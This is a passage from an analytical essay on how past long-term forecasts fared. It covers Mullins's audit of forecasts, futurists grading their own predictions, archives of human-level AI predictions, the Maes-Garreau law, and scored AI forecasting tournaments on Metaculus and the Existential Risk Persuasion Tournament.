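Muehlhauser worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know which kinds of long-term forecast to take seriously. It commissioned a larger study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), from the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology. Bryce's analysts took forecasts with horizons of at least ten years from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. They found 761 specific enough to assess and established what had happened for 435 of them.

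A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length from the forecast date, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years either way. Of the 435 forecasts, 152 succeeded, or 35%. Gordon and Helmer got 11 out of 61 right, or 18%. In Kahn and Wiener's book, 12 out of 32 forecasts succeeded, or 37.5%, though this was a different selection from the one Albright used.

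The RAND panels' 18% success rate should be compared with roughly 50%, rather than 100%. The panels gave an event only a 50% chance of happening by its median date, and a smooth curve through their typical 50% and 90% dates (assuming a lognormal distribution) puts roughly half of all events inside Mullins's window. Their success rate was therefore about a third of what their own probabilities implied. The comparison is rough because some of the dates Mullins used came from Gordon and Helmer's summaries of the world in 1984 and 2000, and were later than the panels' medians. It still points to overconfidence, and it covers many more forecasts than the table of automation items.

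The grading rules produced some odd failures. One UN study forecast that 14.5% of gross world product would cross national borders in 2000. The forecast failed because trade reached that share too early, in 1988. Gordon and Helmer's summary for 1984 included a light rocket weapon for soldiers, and Mullins's researchers decided the bazooka had met the description in 1942. They suspected they had misread the forecast, but it still counted as a failure with an error of 42 years. Two-fifths of all verified forecasts needed at least moderate interpretation.

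In Mullins's data, forecasts based on expert opinion succeeded in 10 of 58 cases (17%), below the 21% expected from picking dates at random. Mullins nevertheless reports that every forecasting method did better than such a guess. She tested whether each method was worse than guessing, found no evidence that any was, and concluded that all were better. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a small sample often can't show whether a method is better or worse than guessing.

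Mullins also left three expert forecasts out of the 58, treating them as outliers because their errors were very large. An appendix to the study repeats the test with all 61 and finds a success rate of 15% and a p-value of 0.04, so by the usual standard the experts did significantly worse than guessing. The other methods with reasonable samples (trend analysis, computer models and scenarios) all had success rates well above 21%.

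Forecasts from quantitative trends did best, succeeding 49% of the time, and the gap between them and expert opinion was far too large to be chance. However, the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the subject or the forecasters. Almost all the expert forecasts came from a single document, Gordon and Helmer's report, while the trend forecasts came from three others. One of those was a UN study of urban and rural population, and the size of cities is easier to predict than inventions.

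Mullins found no loss of accuracy at longer horizons, with success rates of 34% for ten-year forecasts and 36% for those over twenty years. But the margin of error she allowed grows with the horizon, so a thirty-year forecast could be nine years out and still succeed, compared with three years for a ten-year forecast. She also found that forecasters were as likely to put events too late as too early, but this covers only events that happened. Another 187 forecasts were of things that had not happened when her team checked, and many of those were too optimistic by an unknown number of years.

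### Futurists who graded their own work

All these graders worked decades after the forecasts, when most of the original clients could no longer use the results. Kreling checked much sooner, asking the contributors to a 1969 Delphi study to review their predictions (*Should we trust the oracle?*, 1977). The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many of the contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. This is only one study, and the paper's summary doesn't explain why it was chosen, so we can't tell from it how Delphi panels usually turned out. Still, Kreling's check shows that someone could review a long-range forecast within eight years, before its final date, and learn something useful.

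Futurists judged their own field's forecasts more favorably. In 1997 Edward Cornish, a former president of the World Future Society, graded 34 forecasts from a 1967 issue of its magazine, *The Futurist*, which he had edited for many years. He counted 23 hits and 11 misses, a success rate of 68%.

Hines (2009), in *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?*, graded 107 forecasts for 2025 from a book he had helped write in the 1990s. The book came out of a three-year project for 18 large organisations, which had insisted on a best guess about the future. Halfway to the deadline, Hines judged that 71, or 66%, were "on track". Another 24 needed "a boost", eight were due soon and four had already happened.

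Cornish's 68% came from counting events that had happened. Hines's 66% came mostly from estimating whether events would happen, which is a second forecast by one of the original forecasters. Hines found it striking that the figures were so close, even though they measured different things, and took both as evidence that futurists are more accurate than people think.

Hines often graded forecasts generously. One forecast was that energy use per person in advanced countries would fall to 66% of its 1990 level. Hines wrote that this wouldn't happen if present trends continued, but marked it "on track" because he expected attitudes to change. By 2025 energy use per person in rich countries had fallen, but on average by much less than a third. He also marked factory-built housing as on track to become the norm in advanced countries, but in most of them it hasn't. He gave the same rating to a forecast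 that AI would help professionals and carry out routine tasks, and that judgment turned out better.

Hines also asked other professional futurists to grade the same list. More than a dozen did, and their average was 3.42 on a five-point scale, compared with his 4.05. They disagreed most about global cooperation and international tensions. A higher average doesn't always mean that more forecasts succeeded, because a forecast that had already come true scored 1 and one that was merely on track scored 4 or 5.

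Hines also explains why futurists avoid the question of accuracy. When clients ask how past forecasts turned out, futurists first try to change the subject by saying that a forecast is meant to stimulate thinking. If the client persists, they often have no good answer. Many forecasts belong to the clients who paid for them, so futurists can't publish them. Old forecasts become obsolete as conditions change, so there is little reason to return to them. Clients act on a forecast when they receive it or not at all, so in Hines's view its eventual accuracy hardly matters to them.

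The last of these reasons is the weakest. A client can't change a decision made fifteen years ago, but has to decide whether to hire the same futurist again. Hines recognises this when he says that the question about accuracy is really about the futurist's track record. Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle, though a client could keep score privately, or let an outsider publish the total scores without the forecasts.

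His main practical lesson is that forecasters should define words such as "widespread" and "commonplace". Those words were vague enough to make his own forecasts easier to count as correct, and he thinks they partly explain why his colleagues' grades differed from his. He also warns against false precision, and still holds that a useful forecast is better than a correct one that leads to no action.

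### Popular futurists

Some of the most widely read forecasts came from people outside research institutes. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, reviewed a grading of predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and judged their record "fine".

The programmer Dan Luu disagreed and graded popular futurists much lower. *Futurist Predictions*, his review, gives Patrick Dixon, a British writer on business trends, an accuracy of 10%. Luu thinks Dixon saw the big picture much better than the other futurists he reviewed, but not nearly as well as non-futurists such as Bill Gates and the software engineer Steve Yegge. Alvin Toffler, the author of *Future Shock*, made mostly predictions that were too vague to score. In the rest, Luu saw a remarkable ability to pick out important trends that would continue.

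A figure of 10% and a verdict of "fine" can both be reasonable, because people judge forecasts for different purposes. A few good calls among many bad ones may impress someone who wants to know whether writers in the 1960s had any sense of what was coming, but someone deciding whether to act on the next prediction needs to know how often the writer is wrong. Toffler is hard to judge either way, because leaving out his vague statements makes him look more careful than he was, and counting them as failures treats uncheckable statements as false.

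### The missing baseline

Muehlhauser gives three reasons why it is hard to say how good Kahn and Wiener's results were. First, nobody in 1967 asked other experts to estimate the chances of the same hundred innovations, so there is no way to know which ones would have seemed obvious at the time. Second, many of the forecasts were ambiguous, and third, Kahn and Wiener were unclear about how far they were trying to predict. Even without the last two problems, a score of 45% would be hard to judge, because it might be excellent for a list of bold predictions and poor for a list of safe ones.

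Forecasts of quantities that people were already measuring can still be compared with a baseline. Gordon and Helmer's population panel expected 4.3 billion people in 1984 and 5.1 billion in 2000. The actual figures were about 4.8 billion and 6.1 billion. Steady growth of 2% a year, close to the rate at the time, would have given about 4.7 billion and 6.4 billion, which is more accurate than the panel's forecast for both years. Gordon and Helmer noticed that the forecast was well below a simple extrapolation and were surprised by the panel's confidence that growth would slow. Growth did slow, but later than the panel expected.

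For inventions, the only baseline to compare forecasts against is "no change", the prediction that the invention won't arrive. That baseline would beat the RAND panels on personality drugs and household robots, but it would lose on machine translation if the graders waited long enough. It is also too late to poll the experts of 1967, because knowing what has happened since would affect their answers.

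Researchers at RAND found a way round this problem while the postwar field was still growing. In 1971, Dalkey and Brown used short-range predictions and almanac questions, which let them compare groups' answers with the facts and with one another. But the correct answers to these questions were available at once or soon afterwards, whereas RAND had used Delphi to forecast as far as fifty years ahead.

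## Past predictions of human-level AI and the Maes-Garreau pattern

RAND's automation panel was one of many groups and individuals that predicted a date for machine intelligence. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 2018 AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, knew of around 1,300 public predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Many of these name dates that are still to come and can't be scored yet, so researchers have studied the predictions themselves for signs that the forecasters knew something or were guessing.

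### The archive

The Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search for published predictions about AI. They found 257, made between 1950 and 2012. Most gave no date, and some were philosophical arguments that machines could never think. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed the 95 that predicted when AI would reach roughly human ability.

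Few of the 95 predictions stated a year and a probability, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. For a range he took the midpoint, and for a survey he took the median expert's answer. If someone had predicted superintelligence, or something slightly below human level, he used that date unchanged. He used his judgement to assign a year to phrases such as "within thirty years". AI Impacts later pointed out that this method could place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, although the two speakers probably meant much the same thing.

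Armstrong and Sotala expected the predictions to be poor. Psychologists had found that experts do well when they make the same kind of judgement repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts when the first human-level machine will arrive makes that judgement once and may never learn the answer. The data seemed to support this expectation. Experts' predictions commonly differed by fifty years. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 34% put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 39% of the 33 non-expert predictions. Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there was no sign that expertise helped people predict when AI would arrive.

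### The misread column

Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. It did have a column for how each person had made their prediction, with entries such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". The label "expert authority" applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, the same numbers as the supposed experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that their finding was based on a mistake.

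"Expert authority" seems to have meant that a prediction relied on an expert's opinion without further reasons. This put AI researchers who gave reasons, such as the theorist Marcus Hutter, in the non-expert group, and journalists who relied on a researcher's opinion, such as the magazine writer Brad Darrach, in the expert group. Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both. The comparison therefore couldn't show whether experts and non-experts predict alike. A follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), repeated the mistake.

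Armstrong divided the predictors into AGI researchers (people working specifically on general AI), other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else, and then supplied new figures. The table sets his figures beside median dates from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the archive. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and added a few missing predictions, which left 65. Its medians use the earliest year by which each person's statement implied that AI was more likely than not to exist.

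| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups are small. Armstrong's percentages fit 7 of 13 AGI researchers, 6 of 22 other AI researchers, 7 of 15 futurists and 1 of 8 others. A gap as large as the one between the two groups of researchers could easily arise by chance, so the correction removed a finding without replacing it with an equally firm one. Even a real difference wouldn't show who was right, since AGI researchers may expect AI sooner because they know more, or because people who expect it soon choose to work on it.

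The comparison with failed predictions has a separate flaw, as AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains. Short-range predictions fail first, so failed predictions tend to have shorter horizons than the full set even when forecasters' habits haven't changed. Suppose that in 1970, 1990 and 2010, three people predict AI in ten, twenty and forty years respectively. By 2012 five of the nine predictions have failed, and four of those five are for ten or twenty years. If the failed predictions and the full set look alike, as they did in the archive, recent predictors have probably been choosing shorter horizons than earlier ones. It is better to compare old and new predictions directly. AI Impacts did this and found that predictions from before and after 2000 looked much the same, apart from six made before 1980, which were all unusually optimistic.

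Armstrong and Sotala's advice to be much less certain about any date for AI still holds despite both problems, because it is based mainly on how widely the predictions differ.

Grace could find the misread column because Armstrong and Sotala had published their spreadsheet. Someone with only the paper would have seen two similar graphs and had no reason to suspect an error. Mullins's appendix, which restored the outliers, likewise let readers check her study. People who grade others' forecasts need to publish the individual forecasts and grades as well as the totals.

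### The Maes-Garreau law

The predicted dates might reflect hope rather than knowledge. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers, and that they expected the technology to arrive just in time. For a talk in Austria in 1993, she collected public predictions of this "uploading" and compared each date with the predictor's seventieth birthday. Rodney Brooks later wrote that every prediction matched the year the predictor would turn seventy. Maes didn't write up the talk or keep the data.

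In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, turned Maes's observation into a law and named it after her and the journalist Joel Garreau. *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published on his site The Technium, states the weak form of the law, that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. In the strong form, which is what Maes observed, the date falls just before the end of that lifetime. Kelly collected predictions of the Singularity, the point at which machines surpass people and progress becomes impossible to foresee. Even on the generous assumption that everyone lives to 100, only half of the predictions fell within the predictor's lifetime, short of the majority that the weak form requires.

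The weak form of the pattern would be poor evidence of wishful thinking even if it held. A 30-year-old can expect to live about another fifty years, so any shorter estimate they give for human-level AI fits the pattern, however well reasoned it is.

Sotala tested both forms on the archive, assuming that people live to 80. Of 65 usable predictions, 31 put AI before the predictor's expected death and 34 put it after. When he kept only each person's earliest prediction, 19 came before and 27 after, so the weak form fails as a claim about most predictors. He also calculated the gap between the predicted date and the expected death for 37 predictions. Only six were within five years either way, and 21 were within twenty. If those 21 had been spread evenly, five or six would have been within five years. The result was similar in the larger set used for the 2012 paper, where 12 of 55 predictions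 were within five years.

AI Impacts calculated the correlation between predictors' ages and the number of years they predicted until human-level AI, and found it was −0.017. If everyone had named the year of their own eightieth birthday, a 30-year-old would have said fifty years, a 60-year-old would have said twenty, and the correlation would have been −1. If people aged 25 to 75 had each picked a random date between the time of their prediction and their eightieth birthday, it would have been about −0.6.

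This rules out both patterns as descriptions of the whole group. But with at most 65 predictions, the true correlation could be around −0.25, so the test could easily miss a mild tendency, or a strong one in a few people. The archive also contains a few predictions for the very distant future, which can dominate a correlation. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that uploading might save someone from death directly, while human-level AI might not, so Maes could have been right about uploading even though the law fails for AI.

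All these tests use predictions from before the current boom. The closest to a test of predictions from the 2020s is a 2024 survey of 1,026 Swedes, reported in *When Will AI Transform Society* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025). Older respondents expected superintelligent machines beyond human control sooner than younger ones did, as the law predicts (coefficient −0.19). For machines that can do every job as well as people, the coefficient was −0.119, which the researchers did not mark as significant.

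Wishful thinking seems an unlikely explanation for the larger effect, since few people hope to see uncontrollable machines in their lifetimes. The survey also couldn't distinguish between the two forms of the law. Its last answer option was "more than 20 years", so a 30-year-old who expected AI at age 55 and one who expected it at 79 would have chosen the same answer. Zhang and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in late 2019 and found that no demographic trait significantly predicted their timelines after controlling for question wording, though this is only weak evidence about age.

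A simpler habit fits the past predictions better than the Maes-Garreau pattern does. Luke Muehlhauser suggests that when people have no idea when a technology will arrive, they say ten to fifty years, because less than ten seems too soon without a clear path and more than fifty seems overconfident. He noticed that the median forecast had moved about one year later with each passing year. Armstrong and Sotala mention a more cynical explanation, that predicting a date about twenty years off makes a researcher's work sound relevant, and the prediction can't be proved wrong until the researcher has retired.

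A forecaster's predicted date can recede without guesswork or self-interest. Someone who thinks human-level AI has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year, if it hasn't arrived already, should put the median 23 years ahead this year and, if it still hasn't arrived, 23 years ahead again next year. This forecaster could be perfectly calibrated and still seem to be pushing the date back.

### Simon, Minsky and Dreyfus

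The best-known failed predictions come from the first generation of AI researchers. Muehlhauser (2016) looked up many of them for Open Philanthropy and found that people often exaggerate how bold the predictions were.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the champion in a match until 1997. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Muehlhauser points out that Simon, in the same passage, expected people to keep their comparative advantage in some jobs, including work on rough ground and face-to-face service, so Simon may not have meant human-level AI. This defence is only partly convincing, because people can keep a comparative advantage in a job that a machine could also do. Simon's prediction that machines would be capable of any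 human work by 1980 was still wrong.

In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. His denial is plausible, since the reporter, Brad Darrach, whom the archive's spreadsheet listed under "expert authority", made basic errors. Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that a Stanford robot could explore the moon on its own for months, though it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later said that he had shared the view of his colleague John McCarthy, who put an intelligent machine "four to 400 years" away, but Muehlhauser found no record of either man saying anything similar before 1977.

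In 1961, Minsky, then 33, said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016. The prediction fits the weak form of the Maes-Garreau law, but the word "might" makes it hard to score. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation".

In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which meant some time between about 1972 and 1989. The guess assumed that one would be built within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1970 he moved the date of an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. Good was wrong too, but he gave ranges and changed his estimate in public, so readers can see how wrong he was and how far he moved the date.

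The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the opposite case in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in 1965, a year after its Delphi study. He argued that AI went through cycles of early success, grand claims and unexpected difficulty, and that computers would struggle with ambiguity and context in language. Muehlhauser expected a poor argument but concluded that Dreyfus was largely right about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers hardly replied to him. Armstrong and colleagues note that they had some excuse at the time, because he was an outsider who contradicted the people building the machines.

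Dreyfus also wrote that the limits of computers might be near and that nothing could be done at the time directly towards building intelligent machines. He thought progress would eventually need machines that weren't digital. If he meant all digital computers, the AI systems of 2026 prove him wrong, because they run on digital chips and handle ambiguous language well. Muehlhauser thinks he meant computers programmed with the hand-written symbolic rules of the time, and on that reading his claim holds up much better. Since Dreyfus didn't say which he meant or give a date, his admirers and critics can both claim that events proved them right.

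### Kurzweil's 86%

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has made far more checkable predictions than Dreyfus did. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) recounts that Kurzweil rated his own accuracy at 86% in 2010. Of 147 predictions, he counted 115 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning they were off by a year or two. Other writers repeated the 86% figure as proof of his foresight. One of them linked to a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions, and when Luu graded that list, he found an accuracy of 7%.

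Armstrong and colleagues ran a more careful test, breaking the forecasts for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements and giving nine volunteers the list in random order. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011. The volunteers made 531 assessments and rated 27% true, 15% weakly true, 14% weakly false and 32% false. They couldn't classify the other 11%. In total, 42% were at least weakly true, or 48% excluding the unclassifiable ones.

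These figures don't cover the same predictions, so strictness explains only part of the gap between 86% and 7%. But the lenient grader was Kurzweil himself, and the volunteers had nothing to gain from either result. Armstrong and colleagues call 42% impressive because many of the statements were quite specific. They may be right, but there is no baseline to test the figure against, just as there was none for Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations. The gap between Kurzweil's grading and the volunteers' counts more heavily against him. Someone who marks most of his misses as hits has little reason to change his methods, and Luu finds that Kurzweil kept extrapolating exponential growth after earlier extrapolations had failed.

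Kurzweil's forecasts of longer life come closest to what Maes described. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year, so that people could keep postponing death. By 2016 he had moved the date eighteen years later, to 2029. He was 53 when he made the first prediction and will be 81 in 2029. He has been more consistent about AI, keeping to 2029 as the year by which a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation. He has a bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor.

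### Which predictions people collect

A predicted date for human-level AI can be shown to be too early once it passes, but nobody can show that a date was too late until human-level AI exists. So the fact that every failed date in the archive was too early isn't evidence that forecasters are too optimistic. A prediction of 2101 can't yet be shown to be wrong, and people who say "never" give no date to record.

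People who expect AI soon are also more likely to say so in public. AI Impacts compared the archive with surveys of similar groups and found that the dates predicted in the surveys were roughly a decade later, although about half of the surveys showed no clear difference. Muehlhauser adds that the archive draws on a narrow group of people. Of the 65 predictions in the cleaned version, 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011–2012. Most of those interviews appeared on LessWrong, a site MIRI itself had created. A search that started among machine-learning researchers might have produced different dates.

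People still quote Simon and Minsky, but few quote a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, in which only 27% expected human-level AI within twenty years and 42% thought it would take more than fifty. Some leading researchers were optimistic early on, but by 1972 most of the field, or at least most of those who answered the survey, did not share their optimism.

Selection can distort shorter-term forecasts too. The blogger jessicata, in *2025 in ai predictions*, collected predictions about that year, found that most had overestimated AI, and named selection as a possible cause. A list of questions chosen in advance is less vulnerable because it includes events that came earlier than predicted as well as those that came later. A table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares experts' dates for AI milestones with what happened. The experts had expected AI to write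 simple Python programs and to give good answers to questions with no definite right answer by 2026. It did the first in 2021 and the second in 2022. But they had also expected machines to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as people by 2021, and neither had happened when the table was published.

Most errors of pessimism about AI never reach any list of failed predictions. Matthews describes one of his own in *The AI people have been right a lot*. About a decade earlier, he had known people who were staking their careers on AI becoming hugely important, and he thought it was a pretty bad bet. They turned out to be right to a degree he hadn't imagined. He hadn't published a date or a probability, so nobody could have held him to the mistake if he hadn't written about it himself.

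### The dates as they look in December 2026

Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers from 1859, as an example of work that needs insight and whose completion nobody can sensibly predict. They thought its age hinted that a solution wasn't close, but a proof made with AI settled it in November 2026. The case supports their view that forecasts of insight need very wide margins.

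AI systems can now do much of the work of programmers and mathematicians, but no system can do everything that people do for a living. Whether human-level AI is close, or partly here, therefore depends on whether the definition covers intellectual work alone or every job. The early AI researchers in the archive had a median date of 1988, which was wrong on any definition. Among predictions made since 2000, the medians of 2030 for futurists and 2033 for AGI researchers are now quite plausible, at least for intellectual work, and the median of 2101 for the "others" looks far too late. (The figures for futurists and others rest on only six predictions each.)

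So far, AGI researchers' early dates for human-level AI look better than the dates given by people with less reason to be biased, despite a common warning about enthusiasts. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* argues that experts probably underestimate the time to human-level AI because optimists are more likely to enter the field. It argues that this effect is stronger for AGI researchers, and that such biases appear to amount to decades. Selection may well explain why AGI researchers gave early dates, but the dates could still be right.

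In a separate study of AI timelines, Muehlhauser (2016) confidently predicted that high-level machine intelligence would not arrive within ten years. He defined it as a machine that could match the median worker in 95% of US occupations, with at most six months' training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. The ten years ended in 2026 and he was right, since those occupations include plumbing and nursing. He also gave a 70% interval of 10 to 120 years. If he put half of the remaining 30% below ten years, he gave arrival by 2026 a 15% chance, for a Brier score of about 0.02. The forecast would be much harder to score if he had limited his definition to work done at a computer.

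## Scored tournaments and question platforms on AI

Muehlhauser's ten-year forecast was easy to score because he defined his terms before giving a probability. The organisers of question platforms and forecasting tournaments do this for many questions at once. They write each question with a date and criteria, people give probabilities, and the organisers later rule on the answers and publish the scores. This practice is the best evidence that AI forecasting has become more accountable than futurology was. But the scores show that several well-regarded groups, including forecasters chosen for their accuracy on other subjects, expected much less of AI than it achieved.

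### Was Metaculus close to chance?

Metaculus is a website where thousands of people forecast events in science, politics and technology. Its Community Prediction is a time-weighted median of their forecasts. Its Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to people with good records, then moves the result further from the middle to offset common biases.

In March 2023, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, noted that Metaculus's Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.237 in the "artificial intelligence" category. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25, so the user described the performance as close to random. Metaculus replied with an analysis of all the AI questions it had resolved, which included 64 yes-or-no questions with forecasts from 2,052 people and 88 numerical questions with forecasts from 1,114.

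| | Yes-or-no questions (Brier) | Numerical questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The baseline assigns 50% to every yes-or-no question and equal probability to every answer in a numerical question's range. The Community Prediction has a skill score relative to this baseline of 0.17 on the yes-or-no questions and 0.44 on the numerical ones.

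Metaculus argued that 0.207 is a respectable score on hard questions. If an event's true probability is between 30% and 70%, even a forecaster who knows that probability should expect a score worse than 0.207. Metaculus also ran a simulation in which a perfectly calibrated community scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. It concluded that nobody can call the forecasts near chance if the data can't rule out perfect calibration. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and have no skill.

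A more useful baseline is the share of yes-or-no questions that came out "yes", which was 36.5% in the category that started the dispute. A forecaster who said 36.5% every time would have scored 0.232 there, slightly better than the community's 0.237. If the share was similar among all 64 questions, the community's 0.207 was about 11% better than this baseline. So "near chance" is a fair description of the smaller sample, and the larger one shows modest skill. Like Brier's, this baseline relies on hindsight, but a sensible forecaster might have guessed that most of the events wouldn't happen.

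The numerical result is less likely to be luck. When Metaculus resampled the questions, the community did as badly as the baseline less than once in a thousand times. But this baseline is easy to beat, because anyone who knows the current figure can usually rule out much of the range. Metaculus also averaged its scores over the time each question was open, so they partly reflect how well people followed the news as the question neared resolution.

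Metaculus was grading itself, which is a reason for caution. But it had published the scores its critic used, and it pointed readers who wanted to check its reply to its public data.

### A tournament with prizes

Open Philanthropy, which commissioned Mullins's audit of old forecasts, had also commissioned an AI forecasting tournament from Metaculus in 2019, with prize money for the forecasters. The tournament had 111 questions, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers, and an Open Philanthropy researcher compared those answers with the Metaculus Prediction at the time each question closed.

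The forecasts showed no overall bias toward high or low values because two opposite errors cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated AI systems' scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare systems, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Economic indicators also came in slightly below the forecasts, but the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

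This suggests that AI improves on tests faster than people expect, while the attention it gets and its effects on the world lag behind. The researcher gave several reasons to doubt that conclusion. The computing questions were mostly about supercomputers that run numerical simulations, and some of the fastest had none of the chips used for AI. The number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

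The forecasts weren't very accurate either. On Metaculus's logarithmic score for numerical questions, higher is better, and a forecast that treats the whole range as equally likely scores zero. The tournament average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. About 70% of the tournament's forecasts scored above zero.

A Metaculus employee replied that 70% is better than it sounds. Someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice will score above zero only two-thirds of the time, because the correct forecast gives totals like 2 and 12 a lower probability than an even split across all the totals would. He also thought it unfair to compare 0.70 with 2.17, since many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before the answer was known, which is unusual on the site. But forecasts within the tournament didn't become less accurate as that gap grew, so it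 doesn't explain the difference well.

Newer figures cover far more questions, though they aren't limited to AI. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, quotes the abstract of a study of about a million resolved questions on Metaculus and three prediction markets, Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi. The study found that events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time, though it also found biases in some subjects. According to Avi Blizovsky's *A Study from Tel Aviv University* (2026, in Hebrew), the platforms overestimated the chances of events in technology and military conflict and underestimated them in elections.

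A check of Metaculus's AI questions in 2021 had a similar result. On 41 questions about whether a development would happen by a given date, the community's probabilities implied that 17 or 18 would happen, but 11 did.

Forecasters overestimated technology in these studies but underestimated AI benchmarks in the tournament, probably partly because the kinds of question differed. For a development to count by a deadline, someone has to attempt it, and sometimes has to publish it in a particular form. Some events in the 2021 sample didn't happen, apparently because nobody had tried. A benchmark score goes up as soon as a company tests a better model, which companies are usually keen to do.

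### Gold at the mathematics olympiad

Superforecasters are people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, so they might be expected to avoid the errors of a self-selected crowd. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

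By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group had assigned to the results that AI systems later achieved.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
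| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold level in July 2025. Treating the olympiad forecasts as answers to a yes-or-no question gives the superforecasters a Brier score of (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, and a logarithmic score of −ln 0.023, or 3.77. The experts' scores are 0.84 and 2.45. Both groups would have scored far better by forecasting 50%.

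The Brier score makes the two groups look almost equally bad, because it can't go above 1 and both are close to that limit. The logarithmic score separates them more clearly, because the experts had given the event nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Someone who had trusted both groups equally should now trust the experts nearly four times as much on this question.

The olympiad result alone can't show that the 2.3% forecast was unreasonable, but bad luck is a less plausible explanation for all four results together. The same rapid improvement in language models contributed to all four, however, so they aren't independent tests.

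The experts may not have understood AI better than the superforecasters did. Experts on climate technology also expected faster progress than the superforecasters, but their forecasts were less accurate. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. People who work on a technology may simply tend to expect fast progress in it, and in AI that expectation turned out to be more accurate.

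Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

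The Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A forecast of "no change" would have failed on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose quickly, so its good overall result doesn't mean that AI planners should have relied on it. Planners most need forecasters when things are changing fast, and on AI these forecasters were too cautious to help much.

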